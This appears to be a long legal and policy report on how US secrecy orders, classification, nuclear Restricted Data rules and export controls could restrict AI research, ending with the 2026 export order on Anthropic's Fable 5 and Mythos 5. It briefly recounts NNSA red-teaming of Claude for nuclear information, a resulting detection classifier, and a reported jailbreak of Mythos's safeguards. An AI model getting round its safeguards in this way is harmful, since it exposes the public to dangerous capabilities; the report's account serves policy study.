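NSA staff disagreed about whether to classify the invention, according to a declassified NSA document that a reader quotes in the comments below Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research and communications security directorates did not want to classify it. One official argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate disagreed, and the director, Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security".

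That order lasted until October. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes protests and wide press coverage of both cases before the government gave way. No court ordered it to do so. The inventors were unusually well placed to campaign publicly because they could show that much of the underlying knowledge was already public. An AI researcher whose method was really new would find it harder to argue that secrecy was pointless.

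### Effects on later innovation

*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, examines the Second World War programme. The patent office issued about 11,000 orders, especially in fields such as radar and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross compared patenting in fields with many orders and fields with few. Companies shifted their patenting away from the heavily affected fields until at least 1960. He also found that secrecy hindered commercial use and later inventions, though it seems to have succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

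In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues matched patents that had once been under secrecy orders with similar patents that had not. Far fewer later inventions cited the formerly secret patents or resembled them in wording, and these patents did not catch up after the orders ended.

Both findings are plausible, but the secret inventions may have differed from their matches in ways the researchers could not observe, because agencies selected inventions they considered dangerous. The study also cannot include inventions that are still secret. Fewer successors is partly what the government wants, because an order that stops a foreign military from building on an invention will also stop American companies from doing so. For AI, the loss from a secrecy order would depend on how soon another laboratory independently found the same method.

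### What the Act could catch in AI

Developers rarely need patents to protect their most valuable secrets. Model weights are worth protecting because nobody else has them, and a developer can keep them as a trade secret for as long as its security holds. The same is true of a training method that customers cannot work out by using the model. A patent would require the developer to describe the method to its competitors. If the developer never files an application, the government cannot impose a secrecy order on the method, even if officials have learned of it while testing the model.

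Developers that want to publish can do so before filing, because US law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply for a patent. Nestor points out that the America Invents Act, which took effect in 2013, extended this protection to more kinds of disclosure abroad. Nestor adds that the Act gave inventors a reason to publish early, because doing so can prevent a rival's later disclosure from blocking their patent. But many other countries have stricter rules, so an inventor who publishes first may lose patent rights there.

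Even a developer who files first might have time to publish before a secrecy order arrives. Davida and Nicolai each waited about six months for their orders. If the office were equally slow today, a paper on a new training method posted a week after the provisional application would be public for months before any order arrived, and an agency would gain little by requesting one. According to the House committee, the patent office already tries to dissuade agencies from seeking orders on published inventions.

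The Act is more useful against inventions that companies normally patent, such as chip designs, cooling systems and the connections between processors, which competitors can often study once a product is on sale. Secrecy orders could also cover methods for compressing a model or running it on a small military device, particularly if the developer applies for a patent before publishing anything. An order on a chip design could disrupt the company's whole supply chain, because the company would need permission to show the design to any manufacturer that had not already seen it.

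No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the published figures break orders down by agency and type but not by technology, and recipients may be unable to discuss them. The NSA, which requested the encryption orders of 1978, sponsored two new orders in fiscal 2024 after none in the previous four years, but the figures do not identify the inventions.

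In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on whether it should withhold patents whose publication could harm the country's economic security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. That change would have made it easier to withhold a patent on a commercially important AI method with no obvious military use. Congress has not added economic security to the Act, although officials could still argue that an economic advantage in AI affects national security.

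### The First Amendment

A secrecy order on a private inventor is a prior restraint, and Nestor compares it with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government could not justify suppressing documents it had written itself, and she argues that silencing someone who never received a government secret should be at least as hard to justify. She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to meet the standard for a prior restraint, so a court might uphold the Act in general while striking down a particular order.

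Nestor also relies on *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), which she thinks casts doubt on every secrecy order, but she reads too much into the case. An inventor had asked a court to make the government impose a secrecy order on his own method of enriching uranium. The judge called the danger from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized", but was deciding whether the inventor had a right to sue, and the defence agencies had already concluded that his application did not need an order.

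The government's known response to a free speech challenge avoids the constitutional question. In *Damnjanovic v. Department of the Air Force* (2015), two inventors challenged a secrecy order on a system for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The Air Force replied that it had lifted the order, so the inventors could no longer ask a court to declare it unconstitutional, and the judge agreed. An inventor who obeys an order until it ends can therefore lose the chance to challenge it. If the inventor sues earlier, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court.

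If a court did reach the question, the government could argue that nobody has to apply for a patent, and that an inventor who wants a legal monopoly must accept the conditions. Davida's choice between a patent and a journal article supports that argument, but the patent office's position that orders survive the abandonment of an application undermines it. A developer that abandoned its application would get nothing in exchange for its silence, and the order would then look much more like an ordinary ban on publishing research.

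## Classifying research that a private company produced

A secrecy order works only if a developer has applied for a patent. Officials have limited power to classify other private research, because classification normally covers only information that belongs to the government or that someone produced for it. A developer's own research stays outside the system unless the company does something to bring it in. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which Congress controls by statute.

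### The ordinary rule

Presidents write most of the rules on classification. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order still appears to be in force in December 2026. In September, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* described classification as governed almost exclusively by executive order, and no published order seems to have replaced Obama's since then.

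An official can classify information under the order only if four conditions hold:

- the official has *original classification authority*, the power to make something secret for the first time
- the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it
- it concerns one of eight subjects, which include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security
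- the official determines that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A new training method could easily count as a technological matter relating to national security, and an official could probably describe the harm if a rival military learned of it. The obstacle is ownership, because a developer that pays its own researchers to work on its own computers has produced the method for itself. "Control" does not help the official much either. The order defines it as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so the power to regulate a company does not by itself give an agency control of the company's research.

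The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This protects university scientists more than developers, because developers' work is mostly applied and the armed forces already use their models. Another clause forbids classification to restrain competition, so an official could not properly classify one developer's method just to keep it from another developer.

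The government can, however, classify what it learns by testing a private model, because the results are its own product even though the model is not. The White House told agencies in Executive Order 14409 to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a developer's staff may not learn the results if they lack security clearances. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but most of a company's engineers could still be barred from knowing which ability of their model worried the NSA. The company would remain free to publish its own tests of the same ability.

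### Three ways in

A company's work usually becomes classified through a government contract. The agency attaches a document listing which information is classified and at what level, and the company's work on those subjects is done for the government. A developer building a tool for choosing military targets under such a contract would therefore expect to keep much of its design secret.

When a developer supplies an existing model for the Pentagon's classified networks, the prompts and files on those networks are classified, but the developer's own copy of the model, trained before the contract on other data, is not.

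The government can also acquire information that a company developed independently. Under the security rules for contractors in 32 C.F.R. part 117, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified material the contractor already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Buying a training method outright would clearly give the government such an interest. It is more doubtful that a licence to use the method would, for the same reason as under the Invention Secrecy Act. A developer that wants to keep publishing therefore has reason to check what interest the intellectual property terms of a defence contract give the government.

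The third way private research can become classified, and probably the one that matters most for AI, is through classified inputs. Anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, a process called *derivative classification*. Model weights can retain pieces of their training data. If a developer trains a model on intelligence reports, the agency that supplied them will almost certainly treat the new weights as classified, and the developer could not use them in a commercial product. Engineers might also learn a general lesson from the work, such as a better way to train on small datasets. Whether that lesson is classified is much less clear, and a cautious company would ask before using it elsewhere.

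Work in government facilities often combines these routes. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), Trump asked for a plan that includes high-security computing facilities and a test range for AI. The Energy Department also wants to use AI at its weapons sites under the Genesis Mission programme. One project there would use AI to schedule experiments, steer them as they run and diagnose problems, according to Scientific American. A company does not lose ownership of its ideas by entering a government site, but the agreement for using the site normally governs what may leave it, and results derived from weapons data would be classified regardless.

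Under Obama's order, a contractor, licensee or grantee that originates information it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The agency can still classify only information that meets the four conditions, so the provision does not cover all the research of a developer that has a small government contract.

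### What the company takes on

A company needs a *facility clearance* before it can hold classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company on the ground that it needs access for a particular piece of work. For most defence contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's ownership, record and senior managers. The chief executive and the security officer must normally be cleared themselves, and the company has to run a programme to detect employees who might leak or steal secrets.

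The agency also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. Foreign investment does not automatically disqualify a company, but if a foreign shareholder could affect how the company handles secrets, the agency can require safeguards. These range from a board resolution that excludes the shareholder from classified matters to a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the shareholder's shares. Several leading developers have taken money from state-backed funds in the Gulf. Such investors usually hold small stakes without board seats, which the mildest safeguards can handle, but a developer that sold a large stake abroad could put its classified work at risk.

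Individual clearances are a more serious constraint because, with narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold them. AI companies recruit heavily from abroad, so a developer that accepts classified work has to divide its staff. Foreign researchers, however senior, cannot join the project or read its results. Export controls raise a separate problem with foreign staff, even for unclassified technology. The June memorandum offers "willing" companies help with vetting personnel, as part of what *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as a push for deeper partnerships. A developer can accept that help to protect its weights from spies without classifying any of its research.

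Employees with clearances sign an agreement not to disclose secrets, and some must submit future writing for review before they publish it. Courts enforce these agreements much more readily than they approve publication bans on people who never signed one. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agreed review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Joining a classified project can therefore place lifelong limits on an AI researcher's freedom to publish.

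Most people who mark documents as secret are following someone else's decision. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones for 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one. A developer's staff would spend their time applying an agency's guide, and officials admit that the guides work badly. In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force blamed outdated programmes for high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In October the deputy secretary of defense ordered a trial of AI tools to do some of the work.

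A developer that thinks an agency has classified too much can challenge the decision. Obama's order requires agencies to offer review by an impartial official or panel, then an appeal to an interagency committee. The order forbids retaliation, but a company that depends on classified work still has reasons not to annoy the agency that controls its clearance. Classification also expires, usually within 10 years and in most cases no later than 25, though even 10 years is a long time in AI.

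### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act works differently. Congress passed the first version in 1946 to continue the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and replaced it in 1954. The act creates a category called *Restricted Data*, which covers all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium
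- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition of Restricted Data excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. It does not require the government to own the information or pay for the work. On its face, it covers a bomb design that a physicist works out alone at home, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Restricted Data status also has no automatic end date.

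Despite its wording, the third part of the definition would probably not cover an AI company that helps design civilian reactors, because the government has declassified most information about civilian nuclear power since the 1950s. The category now mainly protects information about weapons, naval reactors and methods of enriching uranium.

The Energy Department has been more cautious with private work than the definition suggests. Under rules it adopted in 1997, the secretary or deputy secretary must personally decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and the department must announce the decision without revealing the secret. The only publicly known case was in 2001, when the department applied the designation to parts of a laser enrichment process developed by Silex Systems, an Australian company. Silex was already working with an American partner under an agreement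 between the US and Australian governments, and it did not challenge the decision in court.

### The Progressive case

According to Mark and Scher, *United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrets. The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had no access to classified documents. He had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate on nuclear policy.

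The government asked a federal district court to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case, which the government had lost in 1971. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were mostly historical, while Morland's article contained technical details that could help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The Atomic Energy Act also specifically authorised injunctions, and no such statute had supported the government in the earlier case. Warren thought that free speech could not extend to information destructive enough to end free speech altogether.

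The magazine appealed. While the case was pending, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published Morland's article that November.

The case is a weak precedent. A preliminary injunction is a temporary ruling made before trial, a district court's decision does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed this one. Warren found both that the article met the definition of Restricted Data and that it threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm, the test from the Pentagon Papers case, so his reasoning would not necessarily support an injunction against less dangerous Restricted Data. The episode also showed how hard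 it is to keep a secret that a determined amateur can assemble from public material.

Few later cases have tested the act because prosecutors tend to avoid it. Mark and Scher note that officials often handle leaks through internal discipline, since a trial could reveal more secrets. When they do prosecute, they tend to use other laws. Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel, had shared Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage.

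### When a model produces weapons data

A language model trained on physics textbooks, declassified reports and the open internet might do what Morland did, and much faster. The statutory definition of Restricted Data depends on what the data concerns, so it doesn't matter that no human wrote the answer. *AI “Born Secret”?*, published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. It adds that the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine such outputs, and that there is a high chance of liability even if the model drew only on public sources.

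That last claim probably goes too far. Liability would depend on what the developer did, because a model cannot be prosecuted. The act's main disclosure offence requires a person to intend to harm the United States or give an advantage to a foreign country, or to have reason to believe that the data will be used that way. A developer whose model unexpectedly answers a stranger's question about implosion would usually have neither. Its position would change if the Energy Department warned it that the model gave accurate weapons designs and it kept the model online.

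The government's civil remedy may matter more. The act allows injunctions against imminent violations, so the department could ask a court to stop a developer from releasing such a model. This is one of the few cases in which an existing statute fairly directly supports a demand to delay or withdraw a model, although only for nuclear information. Officials would have the best case against a developer that planned to publish the weights. A developer can block dangerous questions to a closed model or retrain it before offering it again, but it cannot do either to copies that people have already downloaded.

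To prove in open court that a model's answer about bomb design was dangerous, the government would have to confirm which details were correct, and so reveal the secret. Developers can test their models with questions about bomb design, but they cannot reliably judge the answers without cleared weapons experts, and a successful test could leave Restricted Data on an ordinary company laptop.

### Nuclear testing of models

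The Energy Department and Anthropic dealt with this problem by agreement. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing the model Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA experts tried to get the model to give dangerous nuclear information. They did this in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed it was the first time a frontier model had been used in one.

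After a year of these tests, the NNSA produced a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than academic study. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that reads conversations and flags suspicious ones. The partners could not simply exchange examples, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic explains that they instead generated hundreds of artificial test conversations from example prompts that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop reported in *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* that the agency then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly.

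The classifier was right 96 percent of the time in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 artificial prompts, which implies about a dozen mistakes. This is encouraging, but a few hundred invented prompts cannot show how well the tool catches a skilled person who disguises the request over many conversations. Anthropic was already using the classifier on real conversations. The company said early results were good and that it would share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

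Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the project "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The Progressive case counts against that argument, because Morland had no access to secret documents either, and the government still considered his reconstruction dangerous enough to go to court. Khlaaf's scepticism is better founded if it is about whether a model's reconstruction would be accurate, which the published results do not show. Someone with a correct design would still need to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which is the hardest part of building a bomb.

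No law required Anthropic to take part. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden told the Energy Department to develop the capacity to test models for nuclear risks, but Trump rescinded it in a June 2026 memorandum. The new memorandum lists joint red-team exercises among the things agencies may offer willing companies. Refusing would not break the Atomic Energy Act, but a developer that refused would have a weaker defence if its model later gave someone a working design.

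### Review by consent

Scientists have sometimes kept their work secret without being ordered to. In early 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues withheld papers on nuclear fission. Mark and Scher recount that one unpublished result showed that graphite was an excellent material for controlling a chain reaction. German scientists had made similar measurements but got them wrong. They turned to heavy water instead, but never obtained enough of it. Voluntary secrecy may have delayed the German programme considerably, but Szilard and his colleagues were a small group with a common enemy.

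After the failed secrecy orders of 1978, the NSA tried a similar approach with cryptographers. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group with the agency and several professional societies. In February 1981 the group recommended that researchers send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publication. The agency could ask for changes and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed, but an author who disagreed could publish anyway. George Davida, a member of the group and the Wisconsin professor who had received one of the 1978 orders, dissented. He thought even voluntary review would damage research and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

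Many researchers cooperated, and the NSA rarely objected to their papers. The arrangement lost importance as cryptography spread to companies and other countries. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on fast encryption methods by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, obtained a copy and posted it online, and the government took no action against him.

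President Reagan adopted a broader policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Officials had been trying to restrict unclassified papers and conference talks because they feared the Soviet Union would benefit from them. A National Academies panel had concluded in 1982 that universities were a minor source of the leakage and that openness served American science better. The directive largely accepted this view, stating that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and that where national security requires control of federally funded research, the government should classify it. Under the directive, officials should decide before the work begins whether it needs to be secret. If it does not, they should leave the results unrestricted unless a statute provides otherwise.

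The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, and no president appears to have withdrawn it since. It covers less of developers' work than of universities' work, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and contrasts it with proprietary research and industrial development. A developer's paper on why models make certain errors would fit the definition, but its unpublished method for building its next model would not. Because the directive is a presidential policy, it also gives no one a right to sue, and another president could revoke it without Congress's approval.

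### Proposals for a new secret category

Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI want the government to control dangerous AI research much as it controls nuclear secrets. The most detailed recent proposals come from a small group. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote or co-wrote all three works discussed here.

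In September 2025 Mark and Scher examined a scheme in which designated agencies could classify some kinds of AI research, including work by private companies. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as the natural precedent and suggest that it helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since only nine countries have them and no terrorist group is known to. Secrecy surely helped, but the materials for a bomb are also rare, expensive and under international inspection, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

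Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Classification, by contrast, would let approved people continue such research in secret. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) listed 28 ways to check compliance, including auditors inside companies, automated code review and government review of papers before publication.

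The constitutional difficulty arises when someone wants to publish. A statute could declare a training method secret, but Mark and Scher point out that this alone would not prevent publication. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the New York Times obtained them, and the government still had to ask the courts to block publication, and lost. To block publication of AI research, it would have to meet the test that Warren applied to Morland's article. Warren could rely on the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that no comparable demonstration existed for AI, and they doubted that speculative dangers, even existential ones, would be enough. Courts might give somewhat less protection to research done for commercial purposes, but that would not help the government stop a university professor from publishing the same method after finding it independently.

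A new category would also be hard to define. "Design of atomic weapons" has a fairly clear meaning, and few people outside the field have any reason to study it. The methods for training a dangerous model are largely those that companies use for translation software or medical research, and universities teach many of them. Congress could avoid much of this problem with a narrower law that covered, for instance, methods for removing a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Such a law would have a better chance in court, but it would not slow the general progress that worries Scher and his colleagues.

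Another difficulty is the number of people who already know the secrets. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and they work for competing companies in several countries. Many experiments are also cheap. He cites research on the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Eight such chips cost about $250,000 at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. An American secrecy law would not stop a laboratory in Beijing or Paris from running the same experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

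The prospects for secrecy are slightly better at the frontier. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at scale. Few organisations can afford large experiments, so fewer people know which ideas work at scale than know the ideas themselves. That advantage may not last if AI systems come to do most of the research, as Scher expects, because anyone who copied a system would also gain its research ability.

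Developers already hide these results from each other for commercial reasons. A classification law would add criminal penalties and bar uncleared staff, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers who produced the results. Some of them would probably continue the work in another country. The government could protect the same knowledge with less harm by helping companies secure their networks and model weights. The June memorandum already told agencies to offer this help.

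## Export controls on models, know-how and people

Export control law, unlike classification law, covers research that a private company owns and funded itself. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a developer sends its own technology abroad or shares it with a foreign person in the United States. In June 2026 the department used this power to restrict two of Anthropic's models, the first known case of its kind according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

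### From the control list to the licence

BIS, the Commerce bureau that surveys defence industries, also administers the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. An exporter works through roughly five questions:

1. *Is the item on the list?* Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Unlisted American products are still subject to the regulations but rarely need a licence.
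2. *Who will receive it?* A chart shows which countries require a licence for each type of item. BIS also names companies and people, mainly on its Entity List, who need one for things that others can buy freely.
3. *What will they use it for?* Even an unlisted item may need a licence if the exporter knows that it is going to a chemical weapons programme or certain foreign military intelligence services.
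4. *Does an exception apply?* If not, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.
5. *What conditions come with the licence?* BIS can limit it to named recipients, require security measures and reports, and forbid the recipient to pass the item on.

Foreign patent filings go through the patent office's own licensing system instead.

BIS can bypass the list by sending a company an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that a stated item, recipient or use now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters also need less agreement inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of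 BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the other departments do not have to formally approve them (S&P Global, 2026).

### Foreign researchers and Americans abroad

A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a *deemed export*. The regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to a scientist who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada. A researcher on an H-1B work visa is a foreign person, but a green card holder is not.

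Suppose BIS required a licence for sharing a developer's model weights with Chinese nationals, even in the developer's US offices. The developer would have to find out which employees could copy the weights, then either move Chinese citizens without green cards off that work or apply for a licence for each of them. BIS often attaches conditions to such licences, including a plan that sets out which systems and rooms the employee may use.

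In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warns that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, the control would also make recruiting abroad harder for American developers.

BIS can also regulate what Americans do abroad, even if they take no controlled item with them. US persons need a licence to support certain activities, such as foreign chemical weapons programmes. In October 2022 BIS added advanced chip production in China to these activities, and some American engineers at Chinese chipmakers had to stop work. In May 2025 it issued guidance warning that helping Chinese organisations train AI models for military intelligence could also require a licence. These rules do not generally stop a US citizen from joining an ordinary commercial AI company in China.

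The State Department controls weapons separately, under the Arms Export Control Act and its International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The regulations cover technical data about items on the US Munitions List and services such as helping a foreign person design a weapon. They are stricter than Commerce's rules about foreign employees, because the State Department counts every citizenship an employee has ever held. A general chatbot is not a munition, but a developer that adapts a model for a missile's guidance system could well be producing controlled technical data, and would then need permission before a foreign engineer worked on it. According to an article in Just Security, frontier models can probably generate information that falls under the arms regulations or Commerce's rules. Both sets of rules were designed for specific transfers between known parties, so they are poorly suited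 to a model that answers anonymous users on demand.

### Model weights on and off the list

BIS first put model weights on its export control list in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The new item, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's reporting order. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish the weights. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) describes it as banning the export of closed weights to US adversaries. A related provision extended the control to some weights trained abroad on American chips.

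On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS removed item 4E091, the control on weights, only on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months after the announcement. Rozenshtein dates the rescission earlier, to Trump's return to office, and others date it to the May announcement.

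As of early December 2026, no published entry appears to have replaced it. BIS could still restrict a developer's weights with an is-informed letter. It could also add a temporary entry under 0Y521, a holding category for new technology, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests. BIS used that category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. A published entry would apply the same technical threshold to all developers, whereas a letter binds only the company that receives it.

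Item 4E091 never covered open weights. Commerce's regulations also generally exclude *published* technology and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. For example, a researcher can explain an unclassified training method at an open conference with Chinese scientists in the audience. Once a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, people can share them across borders without a licence.

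Under the exclusion, a developer that offers a dangerous model through a monitored service faces more risk from export controls than one that publishes the weights, although anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights. BIS can narrow the exclusion by rule. It did so in 2020 for files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer, which it controls even if someone posts them online. Model weights resemble those files because a machine can run them directly. But a similar rule for weights would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, and BIS would have to explain which weights were dangerous enough to need it.

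### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of them lifted. On 12 June the company received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a copy of the letter described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

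The export order in the letter directly caused the suspension, but it did not tell Anthropic to turn the models off for Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable them for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no quick way to tell users' nationalities.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, meaning get around its safeguards. The government had then asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when it did not. Other reports identified the company as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor,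 already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

The public evidence does not settle this disagreement. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

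A ban based on nationality was a poor response to the jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. That is a reason to delay a release for everybody. Export law let the administration impose such a delay in practice, although Congress has never given Commerce a general power to approve AI models.

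Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again after its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Hegseth welcomed the order and said it vindicated his decision to expel the company. In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, but within two weeks OpenAI had also limited the launch of its new models at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about the technology as well as the company, even if the dispute made them more willing to use compulsion.

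On 26 June Lutnick loosened the order by letting named partners use Mythos 5 without a licence and exempting their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, 18 days after the original letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

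No other is-informed letter about access to a model appears to be public. BIS sends these letters privately, so another developer could have received one that attracted less attention because it did not affect ordinary customers.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce can require a licence only to export something the regulations cover. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control in June: the model weights, dangerous answers from the model, and any use of the model.

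Export control law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. If a developer copies them to a data centre in another country, it has exported them in the ordinary sense. Giving a foreign employee in California access to the files is a deemed export. But a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the weights, so a control on them would have left the public service running.

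The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. A model's answer might meet that definition if it explains how to build controlled hacking software, and the user plainly receives it. This argument would support requiring the company to block specific kinds of answers to foreigners. It is a weak basis for restricting a whole model that also helps people with bookkeeping and homework, unless the safeguards are too poor for the company to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Lutnick's letter did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make.

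*Use of the model.* For years BIS told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which implies that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

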